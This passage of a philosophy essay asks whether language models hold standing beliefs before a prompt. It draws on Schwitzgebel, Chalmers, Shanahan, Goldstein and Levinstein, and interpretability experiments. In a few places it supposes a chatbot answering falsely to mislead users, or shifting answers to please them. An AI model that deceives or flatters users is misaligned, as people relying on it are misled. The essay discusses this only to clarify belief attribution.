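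We still have to say which propositions count as beliefs. Audi's textbook describes Susie, a two-year-old who hears a tachistoscope, a device that flashes images very briefly. She can believe that the thing on the table is making a noise, but not that the tachistoscope is, because she has no idea what a tachistoscope is. For the same reason, she can't believe that it is bedtime or the tachistoscope is making a noise, even though this follows from her belief that it is bedtime. So someone who believes p doesn't believe "p or q" for every q. We could count only propositions that a person understands and would agree with. This would exclude the ones about the tachistoscope, but it would still count the claim about 112 and 3 as something people believe before they have added the digits.

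Byrne counts as beliefs only what a person has stored, and sees no obvious problem with a person storing all of them. Someone can believe the generalisation that, for every number above one, the earth does not have that many suns, without believing each instance separately. Byrne also doubts many of the usual examples. People readily say that elephants don't wear pyjamas in the wild, but they may well hesitate if then asked whether they have always believed it. It is also natural to say that we did not believe a stopped clock is right twice a day until someone pointed it out, even though it is obvious.

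Byrne adds that being disposed to believe something is not believing it, just as being disposed to break is not being broken. This comparison assumes that believing is like being broken. It won't persuade anyone who takes belief to be a disposition, because they will say that believing is more like being fragile.

Counting only what is stored gives the right result for Tom, but it is hard to apply to Cynthia. Suppose she has stored that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. Then, strictly speaking, she doesn't believe that there is beer in the fridge unless she has stored that as well. Schwitzgebel imagines varying nine features of her belief, such as the brand, the price and the location, with ten possible values for each. This gives a billion closely related beliefs. Storing even 1% of them would take ten million separate representations of one minor set of facts. In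 ordinary life, we say that Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge without asking which of these beliefs she has stored.

One compromise is to count as beliefs both what a person has stored, which Schwitzgebel calls their core beliefs, and whatever obviously follows from it. Cynthia then believes that there is beer in the fridge, whether or not she has stored that exact thought. But anyone who knows the digit rule for divisibility by 3 would also believe that 112 is not divisible by 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that how swiftly a person can derive something is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what they tacitly believe and what they could merely work out.

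Obvious steps can also add up to something that isn't obvious. If everything that follows obviously from a belief is also a belief, we can apply the same rule to the new belief, and then again. Someone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would then believe theorems that took mathematicians centuries to prove. To avoid this, we could allow only a few steps from what the person has stored. Even two steps cause trouble if someone has stored both p and not-p without noticing the conflict:

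1. From p, it follows that p or q.
2. From "p or q" and not-p, it follows that q.

Since q can be anything, this person would tacitly believe everything. Schwitzgebel raises this problem too. A defender could count only the steps a person would be inclined to take, and few people would reason from a contradiction in this way. But what someone tacitly believes would then depend on how they tend to reason as well as on what they have stored.

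If people store information in something like a map, they don't need a separate sentence for each belief. A single map of the solar system shows that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten and so on. Cynthia could likewise have a single mental picture of the fridge door, and we wouldn't have to decide which of her billion beliefs were core. This view also explains why the case of 112 seems different, since nothing in the digit rule depicts that number. But it doesn't sharply separate what someone believes from what they could work out, because a passenger who knows a railway map well may still have to count the stops between two stations.

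Palermos discusses a more radical view, epistemic presentism, on which there are no dispositional beliefs and people believe things only in the present. This avoids crediting anyone with too many beliefs, but it implies that Inga had no belief about the museum until she recalled the address.

None of these answers fits every case. A better guide is whether the person would react to a mistake about the fact before anyone raised the subject. Cynthia would be surprised to find 102 bottles in her fridge, and Mary would notice a form that gave her height as eighteen feet. But Tom might see "25 × 16 = 420" and not notice the error.

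### Where does a model's answer come from?

A language model that gives a correct answer may have retrieved it, inferred it from other facts, guessed it or taken it from the wording of the question. Chalmers suggests that a model's standing beliefs are in its weights, but its ability to infer new things is there too, so the weights would hold both a memory like Ruth's and a method like Tom's. If we know that an answer came from the weights and not from the context, we still don't know whether the model retrieved it or worked it out.

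The wording of the question is the easiest of these sources to check. If a user asks, "The capital of Texas is Austin, isn't it?", a yes is weak evidence of belief, because the model might also say yes if the user suggested Houston. Researchers can ask an open question instead, or suggest wrong answers as often as right ones.

Guesses are harder to rule out. A model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and repeating the question will often reveal the guessing. But a guess can also be consistent. A model that always gave a country's largest city as its capital would answer "Paris" every time for France, and we would discover the rule only when it answered "Sydney" for Australia. Correct answers are therefore better evidence where the obvious rule of thumb fails, as it does for Texas, whose capital is Austin but whose largest city is Houston.

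Researchers can tell an inferred answer from a retrieved one by interfering with a step that only the inference needs. Zahedi and colleagues did this by replacing Texas with California in Gemma's activations. If Gemma had retrieved "Austin" as the ending of the sentence about Dallas, the swap should have made little difference, but the answer changed to "Sacramento". On this question, Gemma was more like Tom than Ruth. It may well have retrieved the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but the result is not evidence of a separate standing belief about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

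Speed is even less useful for telling retrieved answers from inferred ones in a model like Gemma than it is in people. Gemma passes every token through the same layers, so it takes about as long to produce either kind of answer, unless it writes out intermediate steps first. Finding the answer in the activations before the model starts its thinking, as Zahedi and colleagues often did, does not help either, because the model has already processed the question by then and could have inferred the answer while doing so.

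In arithmetic, a model's pattern of mistakes can help researchers tell whether it has memorised answers or has a method for working them out. If it gets 25 × 16 right but often fails on similar products that are less common in its training text, it has probably memorised the answer. If it does just as well on long products that almost certainly never appeared in that text, it has a method. But it might also have memorised the common products, so researchers would again have to interfere with the intermediate steps to find out how it got 400 on a given occasion.

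Even if the model retrieved the answer, it might be in the same position as Audi with the bird. The model had the information before the question, but its belief, if it has one, may have begun only when it was asked. It isn't obvious that anything in a model's training amounts to taking a fact to be true. To answer this worry, we would need to show that the stored fact affects what the model does when nobody has asked about it.

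### Does the difference matter?

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel argues that an account of belief should focus on what we care about when we say that someone believes something, and should assume as little as possible about the mind's inner workings. For example, we want to know whether Cynthia has beer, and we don't care which of her beer beliefs are core and which are tacit. Schwitzgebel also doubts that existing methods could distinguish the two. Cynthia might answer a question about Lucky Lager more slowly than one about beer, but the delay could come from processing the words. Activity in brain regions associated with explicit inference could also have many other causes.

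Someone who thinks Audi's distinction doesn't matter can use the same reasoning. A customer who wants to know the price of 16 postcards can rely on Tom just as well as on Ruth. Someone who looks things up with a language model is in the same position, and it would be pedantic to deny that the model believes its answer just because it combined two facts to get there. This is a good reply for many everyday purposes.

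But it sometimes matters what a person believed before anyone asked. Schwitzgebel rejects a sharp line between core and tacit beliefs, but accepts that believing something differs from being disposed to believe it, even if the border is fuzzy. Suppose a receipt gives the price of 16 postcards at 25 pence each as £4.20. Ruth would see the mistake, but Tom might hand over the receipt without noticing, even though he would have worked out the right price if the customer had asked.

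The difference also affects whether someone has lied. If Ruth tells the customer that the cards cost £4.20, knowing that they cost £4 and meaning the customer to believe her, she is lying. If Tom says the same thing because he read it off the receipt, he is only being careless, even though he, like Ruth, will say 400 when someone asks him for 25 × 16 a minute later.

A model that works out the truth only when someone asks it a neutral question could still answer consistently, as Tom would, and so pass Ren and colleagues' test for belief. Its earlier wrong answer would then look like a lie, even though the model had not yet worked out the right one. The risk of this mistake is small for a fact like the capital of Texas, which the model probably did not work out from other facts. It is greater for a sum, or for a conclusion that depends on several facts. In those cases, researchers would need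 evidence that the model had already reached the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

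## What else must a believer be disposed to do?

Ruth and Tom would both say "400" if someone asked them for 25 × 16, but only Ruth would notice the mistake on the receipt before anyone asked. She would also be surprised to hear a colleague quote £4.20 for the cards. According to dispositionalism, a belief is a wide pattern of dispositions to respond in ways like these, and giving the right answer is only one of those ways. Like fragility, the pattern can last while nothing triggers it. So if a language model has the whole pattern before a user types anything, a dispositionalist can say that it already has the belief. We still need to know which responses belong in the pattern.

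### Acting as if something were true

Robert Stalnaker, whom *AI Wellbeing* quotes, defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. R. B. Marcus similarly holds that a believer, given their desires, needs and surroundings, is disposed to act as if the belief were true. Inga wants to see the exhibition, and walking to 53rd Street will get her there only if the museum is on 53rd Street. Her readiness to walk there is therefore part of believing that the museum is there.

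Because the definition mentions desires, no single action shows what someone believes. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. He will go there only if he wants to meet her and knows the way. If he wants to avoid her, he will stay at home because of the same belief. Similarly, a chatbot that believes Austin is the capital of Texas would say "Austin" if its goal is to inform the user, but "Houston" if its goal is to mislead them. We can't infer a belief from the answer without some view of the system's goals, which has to come from the rest of its behaviour.

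*AI Wellbeing* finds a fuller range of behaviour in the language agents of Smallville, a simulated town. A program records each agent's observations and goals as sentences in a file, and a language model uses them to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. The best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the file, which can be there long before the agent acts on it. A behavioural dispositionalist can therefore say the agent believed it before acting on it.

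The behavioural definition implies that a simple program that learns by trial and error has beliefs, as long as it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. If believing were only a readiness to act, however, Galen Strawson's weather watchers would have no beliefs, although he imagines them as creatures that have beliefs and hopes about the weather but cannot act on them.

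### The wider pattern

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, deals with the weather watchers by adding phenomenal dispositions (to have certain conscious experiences) and cognitive dispositions (to enter further mental states) to the behavioural ones. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is behaviourally disposed to say so, look there when they want one, and offer one to a thirsty guest. They are also phenomenally disposed to feel surprised if they open the fridge and find none, and cognitively disposed to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster a dispositional stereotype. To have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough, much as being hot-tempered means matching the stereotype of a hot-tempered person. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, including the disposition to say yes when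 asked.

A believer doesn't always respond in the way that fits the stereotype. Joe may be too stingy to tell a thirsty guest that he has beer, but his silence doesn't count against his believing that he has some, because his wish to keep the beer explains the silence. Schwitzgebel also excuses people who have blacked out. There is no general rule for telling excused failures from the rest, but excused failures tend to occur only in particular circumstances. Once the guest goes home, Joe behaves like anyone else who believes he has beer. We can look for the same pattern in a language model. A model that says "Houston" while playing a character who is bad at geography, and goes back to "Austin" when the game ends, has an excuse that a model lacks if it says "Houston" now and then for no apparent reason.

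We might excuse a stored model's failure to respond, as we do for someone who has blacked out, because the failure ends as soon as someone loads the weights. But the weights alone can't respond to anything, so a critic could say that the dispositions belong to the running system, not the file.

Some people match only part of a stereotype. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but in speech she correctly treats words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, and criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs. But she is afraid when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in certain moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is absorbed in a client's account and not thinking about her son.

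She is in between believing it and not believing it. She doesn't have a middling degree of confidence, since she is quite sure of one thing in some situations and quite sure of the opposite in others. Once we have described how she would respond in each situation, there is nothing left to find out about what she believes. So there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether someone believed something before being asked, even for an observer who knows everything about them.

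The same could be true of a model that names Austin as the capital in a quiz but sends visitors to the Texas state capitol in Houston when it writes a travel itinerary. A representationalist, who takes a belief to be an internal representation, would still want to look inside the model. Schwitzgebel would only describe the mixture of dispositions. Some mixtures are too familiar to trouble us. Schwitzgebel recognizes the surnames of many college acquaintances but can't recall them unprompted, and a model that can pick out the right answer only from a list may be in a similar state.

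### Belief with an asterisk

A theory that includes conscious experience is hard to apply to a machine if nobody can agree on whether the machine has any. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, therefore defines a second concept, belief*, which requires the behavioural dispositions and those cognitive ones that we can define in terms of behaviour. It leaves open whether the system has experiences. A language model has a belief* if it meets roughly five conditions, which we can apply to the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas:

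1. When someone asks directly, the model consistently states the fact or something that agrees with it. It says "Austin" however the user words the question.
2. It frequently states the fact when it is relevant to something else the model is writing. A history of the Texas legislature mentions Austin, although the user asked only about the legislature.
3. It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it. It doesn't say that Texas has its capital on the Gulf coast.
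4. When the fact and the model's other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes that too, or enters a state that makes it easier to write later. Told that a user wants to protest outside the governor's office, it recommends going to Austin.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against the fact. It doesn't switch to Houston because a user sounds doubtful, though it may do so if it reads a credible report that the legislature has moved the capital.

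A quiz tests only the first condition and part of the third. The second and fourth concern what the model does when nobody has asked about the capital, which is how Ruth differed from Tom. All five conditions describe what the model *would* write, so the model could meet them before it had written anything about Texas. Its first answer would then be evidence of a belief* it already had.

Schwitzgebel concluded in March 2025 that language models were stable and drew the right inferences about widely shared facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and that this was probably enough for belief*. But models did not meet the conditions in general. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it ranked waffles above eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unreliable about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply it answered iron, gave iron the atomic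 number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and changed its answer to cobalt. Many people who know some chemistry would also have to count along the table, so they may not have believed the answer beforehand either. But unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they would reliably get to cobalt, as Tom reliably gets to 400.

That verdict applies to the models of early 2025, and there is now evidence that more capable models are more coherent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In one area, the party game Werewolf, a model had to judge whether a certain player was the werewolf. Sixteen prompts per case elicited this judgment in different ways, some as a probability and others as a decision, such as whether to vote the player out. The researchers inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the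 others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly roughly 80–95% of the time, while weaker models were much less predictable. Weaker models also tended to require better odds before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet, an inconsistency largely absent in the strongest model.

This is good evidence that a capable model's decisions fit its stated opinions, which is part of what belief* requires. It is weaker evidence of standing belief, because a model can't have an opinion about a particular game of Werewolf until it reads the transcript. Sometimes the opinion forms even later. When two of the models reasoned about a case before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning they happened to produce. So in a doubtful case, much of the opinion may come from the reasoning,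 and the answer needn't reflect an opinion the model held beforehand.

The fifth condition, stability, is easier to study with facts that models learned in training. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. They estimated which statements a model took to be true, then measured how often the model's support for each one survived when they paired it with other statements the model did not reject. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but its support for the Oslo statement might be less stable because it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Across twelve models, beliefs about city locations typically survived 88% of such pairings, compared with 71% for beliefs about what medicines treat.

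Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar initial support, the less stable ones moved more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. A model's commitment can therefore be fragile even when its first answer is confident, and two facts that it states equally firmly may differ in how well they meet the fifth condition. Neither study included questions about manganese, but together they suggest that we should apply Schwitzgebel's conditions to each fact and each model separately, rather than generalize the 2025 results to all language models.

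### What would make sense of the behaviour?

Interpretationists look at all of a system's behaviour together and ask which beliefs and desires would make it rational. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts from scratch and has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time. He held that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about the speaker's beliefs is all there is to know about them. David Lewis imagined starting with all the physical facts about a person. On his view, the right beliefs and desires to attribute are those that fit best, assuming that people mostly do what serves their desires, given their beliefs, and mostly believe what their evidence supports. Daniel Dennett called predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent the intentional stance, and he held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted well this way is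 a believer in the fullest sense.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman put the idea in a form that researchers can apply to language models. Under their 2025 definition, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, having a belief amounts to being predictable in this way, so the results about Werewolf would be more than a sign of belief.

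Whether an interpretationist can attribute a belief to a model before it answers depends on what evidence the interpreter may use. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same text, except that the second copy's text names Houston instead of Austin as the capital of Texas. Nobody has yet asked either model about Texas. If only past behaviour counts, the interpreter has no reason to attribute different beliefs to them. If what the models would do also counts, their beliefs already differ, as Otto's and Twin Otto's do before they open their notebooks. The second view is more plausible, because an interpreter limited to past behaviour could hardly attribute any belief that people had not yet acted on.

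The theory can also rule out a prior belief. If we suppose that Tom already believed that 25 × 16 is 400, we will wrongly predict that he would object to the receipt. A better interpretation is that he believed a few simpler things and could multiply. This result depends on how rational we assume he is, since a perfectly rational Tom would already have known the answer. Interpreters therefore have to allow for the limits of the people and models they interpret.

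It is harder to attribute beliefs to a language model if its answers change when a question is reworded slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, and offer two replies. The first is that each session with a model is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent that plays chess on Tuesday need not share the interests of one that wrote poetry on Monday. The second is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its shifting answers show that it doesn't always say what it believes.

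If each session is a separate agent, as the first reply holds, that agent can't have believed anything before the session began, though it might still believe something before it states it. If a single agent lasts from one session to the next, as the second reply holds, its belief about Austin could last too, but its answers would be a less reliable guide to that belief. The second reply also needs independent evidence of the goal, because otherwise we could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

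In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests a way to keep using this method without settling whether interpretationism is true. He describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour, by a suitable method, as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. Inga, for example, both quasi-believes and believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. A programmer can ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, and get a useful answer, without first deciding whether machines have beliefs. Chalmers accepts that models are inconsistent on some subjects, but thinks they are consistent enough on many others for interpretation to work there.

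### Is this too cheap?

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold. We could say that it believes the room is below 20 degrees and wants it to be warmer, and we would correctly predict what it does next. If that is enough for belief, then saying that a language model has beliefs says little about it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's quasi-states. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a therapist largely by turning users' statements into questions. Congdon argues that, by Chalmers's definition, we could say ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about its users. Yet a modern language model seems to differ from ELIZA in kind, and Congdon thinks that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has real beliefs and desires.

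Some interpretationists accept that a system needs very little to have beliefs. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that their theory allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and does not require consciousness or intelligence. Dennett's reply sets a higher standard, on which a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat fails, because a short description of a temperature switch tells us everything that talk of its beliefs would. ELIZA arguably fails too, since its rules for rearranging sentences explain its behaviour better than a wish to know its users would.

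Language models do better by this standard. We can't in practice predict from billions of weights what a model will recommend to someone who wants to protest outside the governor's office in Texas, but we can predict it by supposing that the model believes Austin is the capital. Dennett's standard makes more sense if a good explanation has to capture a pattern that a description of the parts would leave out, whether or not someone could also predict the behaviour from the parts. If the standard instead required that nobody could predict the behaviour from the parts, models would lose their beliefs once researchers learned to read the weights, and people would lose theirs once neuroscience advanced far enough.

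A program with one line of code, which prints "Austin" whenever someone types "What is the capital of Texas?", would not meet this standard, because that line explains everything the program does. If our only evidence about a language model is that it answers this one prompt correctly, we can't yet tell it apart from that program as far as this fact is concerned. The objection that dispositional belief is too easy to attribute is therefore a good one when we infer a belief only from a model's readiness to state a fact. The objection is weaker when the same supposed belief also explains what the model does in many otherwise different situations.

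### Contact with a shared world

Some philosophers would reject even a rich pattern of responses from a chatbot as evidence of belief, because they think something more basic is missing. Others think less would be enough. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue directly from ChatGPT's ability to answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that it has beliefs and desires. This gives sceptics some reason to explain how a system could do these things so well without any beliefs. But a sceptic can reply that "answering" is a loose description of what the system does. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show when a belief began, since Tom can answer questions too.

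*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) sets out the sceptic's reply. Alice asks Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, gives her the same answer. Alice may casually remark that both of them knew. But Bob can check his answer by looking at a map, asking someone, or going to see, whereas the bare model only predicts which words are likely to follow others. It is likely to continue "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", but doing so doesn't involve knowing any fact about the world. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but we don't think that an encyclopedia believes its entries. The sceptic can therefore say that, before the prompt, the fact about Austin is in the model's weights without the model believing it.

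Goldstein and Levinstein reply that text can connect a model to the world indirectly. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes what happens inside the model. A capable model may also form hypotheses about what produced its training text, much as scientists do about things they can't see. These replies help explain how a model's internal states could be about cats or capitals, but they don't fully answer Shanahan, who asks how the system could find out that it was wrong. A third reply, which does answer him, is that many models now take in images and some control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up.

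Shanahan largely agrees with this. In the 2024 clarification, Shanahan says the argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and was never meant to show that such systems can't have beliefs. The word applies most naturally when someone goes to see whether a pot is full of water and changes what they say and do accordingly. A simple chatbot can't go and look, but as developers add cameras, web access and robot bodies, we need fewer caveats when we speak of belief. The requirement concerns what a believer can do in general, not each of its beliefs. A prisoner in a windowless cell can't check any facts about Texas but can still believe them, because he is disposed to check facts when he can.

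Shanahan considers it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. This would exclude a bare model whose weights are sitting on a disk. It is less clear that it would exclude an agent with a camera and a web browser that is idle between tasks, since a sleeping person is also idle but still has beliefs. Shanahan's argument therefore gives us more reason to deny beliefs to the weights than to a larger system that uses them.

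### Being able to change one's mind

Grace Helton, in an argument Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, claims that a state is a belief only if you are able to revise it in response to strong evidence. She reasons that you ought to give up a belief when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you can be obliged to do something only if you are able to do it. Since a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, a sceptic can argue that nothing stored in them is a belief.

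Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can learn from its context, since it takes account of a user's corrections and examples at least until the conversation ends. But they also notice that this reply might defend only the model's occurrent beliefs. The conversation changes the model's activations but not its weights, so Helton's argument could still rule out dispositional beliefs. The model would then believe that Austin is the capital of Texas only after someone had raised the subject.

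This is the most direct sceptical argument against a belief held before the prompt, but its requirement may be too strict. A woman with a memory disorder, for example, might have learned years ago that the museum is on 53rd Street. Every afternoon, her daughter tells her that it has moved. She accepts this and plans accordingly, but by morning she has forgotten, and she sets off for 53rd Street again. We would naturally say that she believes each morning that the museum is there, although nothing she learns has a lasting effect on that belief. If so, a standing belief can survive contrary evidence that its owner accepts only temporarily. A defender of Helton could reply that the woman is ill, and that people in general can revise such beliefs permanently, whereas a model with fixed weights never can.

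Developers can retrain a model, but it isn't obvious that this makes the model able to change its mind. We would hesitate to say that a person had this ability if they could give up a belief only through brain surgery. A dispositionalist has a better answer, close to Clark's defence of the notebook, which is that the updating need not happen where the information is stored. If a model would change its answer, and everything that depends on it, after reading good evidence, then it is disposed to respond to evidence before the conversation starts. Whether this is enough depends on whether a believer must be able to keep what it learns.

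### Does belief need experience?

Schwitzgebel's original account implies that a system without conscious experience could be at most an in-between believer. It might say and infer everything a believer would, but it would never feel surprised to find the fridge empty. Believers don't have to be having a relevant experience all the time. The sleeping woman is still disposed to feel surprised if she wakes up and reads that Lyon is the capital of France. A system that can't have experiences lacks that disposition whether it is running or not.

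*AI Wellbeing* points out that few theories of belief require a believer to be disposed to have conscious experiences. If advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The paper adds that, as far as its authors know, Schwitzgebel gives no argument that including experience explains more than a theory limited to behavioural and cognitive dispositions. Schwitzgebel does hold that experience is part of what we care about in a belief. You care what a friend thinks of your new boyfriend's plaid dungarees partly because you want to know what she privately feels, as well as what she will say. This is a good reason to include experience when we talk about friends, but a weaker one when we ask whether a model's advice about Texas rests on a belief about the state's capital, because there we mostly want to know what the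 model will write.

Schwitzgebel expects ordinary language to move in that direction. Suppose a robot nurse leaves some pills in a drawer in the evening, and someone moves them during the night. In the morning the robot finds the drawer empty and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. It will be natural to say that the robot believed all night that the pills were there. On Schwitzgebel's view it strictly had a belief*, but he expects people to drop the asterisk eventually because it is hard to pronounce. If "belief" changes its meaning in this way, people who want to know whether the robot was surprised by the empty drawer will need another word for what they are asking.

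## Must the fact be stored inside the model before it is stated?

Suppose the robot nurse puts the pills in the drawer in the evening and will go back to the drawer in the morning. According to representationalism, the robot believes overnight that the pills are there only if it contains something that represents them as being there and is ready to guide what it does next. For a dispositionalist, something inside the robot must explain why it will go to the drawer, but no part of it has to correspond to this particular belief. So if representationalism is true, whether an idle language model believes that Austin is the capital of Texas depends on what its weights contain, and not only on what it would say.

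Jerry Fodor gave representationalism its best-known form. Ludwig's *Dispositionalism, Yay!* summarises it as the view that people think in inner symbols that combine much as words do, and that each belief is a sentence made of these symbols in a "belief box". The box stands for the role a sentence plays, not a place in the brain. A farmer who hopes it will rain and a neighbour who believes it will may have the same inner sentence, but only the neighbour will take in the washing because of it.

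### Why suppose that beliefs are stored representations?

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a view of this kind with evidence from psychology. In a 1959 experiment, participants turned knobs to no purpose, and the experimenters then asked them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those paid $1 for this lie later reported liking the task more than those paid $20 did. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, $20 was reason enough to lie, but lying for $1 conflicted with people's belief that they were good. They resolved the conflict by unconsciously coming to believe that the task had been fun. On this view, beliefs are internal states that act on one another according to laws, and a list of people's dispositions could describe the change without explaining it.

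Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use the example of the sleeper effect, in which a claim becomes more credible to someone who isn't thinking about it. Someone reads a rumour in a newspaper they distrust and dismisses it. Weeks later the rumour seems more credible, because they remember the claim but no longer connect it with the newspaper. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it unclear why a disposition would grow stronger if nothing ever triggered it. But a rubber band can turn brittle in a drawer without anybody stretching it. We explain this by a change in the rubber, and the sleeper effect likewise calls for a change in something the person has stored. This doesn't show that they have stored an inner sentence stating the rumour.

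The form of a representation seems to matter more when people sort cards. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. The delay makes sense if the second group's belief about the task contains two negations, which they have to work through for each card. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions, but then has to explain why they differ.

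Schwitzgebel replies to a strong version of representationalism, in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum, which makes four commitments:

1. Presence: normally, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge has a representation with that content somewhere in their mind.
2. Discreteness: the representation is either there or not there. Apart from rare or brief exceptions, it can't be 23% present.
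3. Kinematics: beliefs and desires cause rational actions, and beliefs cause further beliefs, by interacting in virtue of their specific contents.
4. Specificity: each rational action comes from retrieving particular beliefs and desires, and not others that are closely related to them.

When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, she believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, and that there is beer where her roommate usually puts it. The theory's last two commitments imply that some exact set of these beliefs sent her to the kitchen. It is hard to say which ones, and Schwitzgebel considers this difficulty, which he calls the Problem of Causal Specification, a sign that the theory has gone wrong. We shouldn't expect Cynthia's trip to have a single cause that one sentence could state exactly, any more than we expect the First World War to have had one.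 Dispositionalism avoids the problem by leaving open what mechanism produces her behaviour, although that mechanism may well involve representations.

The view that a belief is either stored or not is hard to reconcile with slow forgetting. A man may forget a former colleague's name over many years. At first he recalls it at once, later he can only pick it out from a list, and in the end he doesn't recognise it, but his belief doesn't disappear on any particular day. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the name may still be in his memory while fewer and fewer cues retrieve it. They also say that Geraldine has stored both the belief that her son smokes marijuana and the belief that he doesn't, in separate fragments of memory that different situations activate. Moore and Botterill (2023) also defend representationalism in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, and point out that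 people store beliefs in various formats.

These replies make representationalism more plausible by making it more flexible. But if a belief can be stored in one fragment and not another, can take any of several formats, and can be easier or harder to access, it is no longer obvious what the engineer would have to find in the robot.

### What do the weights contain?

Gemma's weights don't contain the sentence "Austin is the capital of Texas". They are about four billion numbers, which training adjusted gradually on all kinds of text, so the same number may help the model name a capital and write a soup recipe. The fact isn't stored in the weights if each belief needs its own inner sentence, but a pattern across many weights might still count if beliefs can have many formats, as Moore and Botterill hold. We say that a compressed photo file stores a picture, even though it doesn't contain a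 separate number for each dot. The comparison is imperfect, because software can recover only one picture from the file, whereas a model also gives answers that it works out rather than retrieves.

Discreteness is no better as a criterion. During training, the probability that a model continues a sentence with "Austin" might rise slowly from almost nothing to 92%, and there may be no single step at which the model acquires the fact. Tom would come to remember the answer to 25 × 16 just as gradually.

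A running model comes closer to satisfying kinematics. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced Texas with California in Gemma's activations, the answer changed to Sacramento, as it should if the model was combining a state with a request for its capital. But this interaction was between activations, and weights stored on a disk don't interact.

Specificity is difficult because Gemma passes every token through all its layers rather than looking up a single record. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised this problem about much smaller networks in 1990. They argued that if a network stores all its information in the same connections, we can't sensibly ask whether one belief rather than another produced a particular answer. They thought this would threaten the whole idea of belief if human minds worked the same way. The California experiment suggests that they were too pessimistic,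 at least about activations, because replacing one piece of information had the effect we would expect from its content.

So the weights don't clearly satisfy any of the four commitments. This is a strong argument against attributing standing beliefs to a model only if people do satisfy them, and Schwitzgebel doubts that they do. If the sleeping woman's brain doesn't contain a discrete sentence about Paris either, then lacking one doesn't distinguish the model from her.

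Unlike Fodor, Chalmers doesn't require a language of thought. He proposes that a model can have dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. He also allows for attitudes in a broader sense, which don't require a mind and which even a thermostat may have.

The division is useful but not exact. If a user tells a model that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model can still use this information an hour later in the same conversation to help plan the user's week, even if the meeting hasn't come up since. In the meantime, the information functions as a standing belief, although it was never in the weights. The weights also contain much that isn't belief, such as the model's grasp of grammar and its methods for doing arithmetic. With Chalmers's proposal, we know where to look for a belief about Austin, but we still need a way to recognise one.

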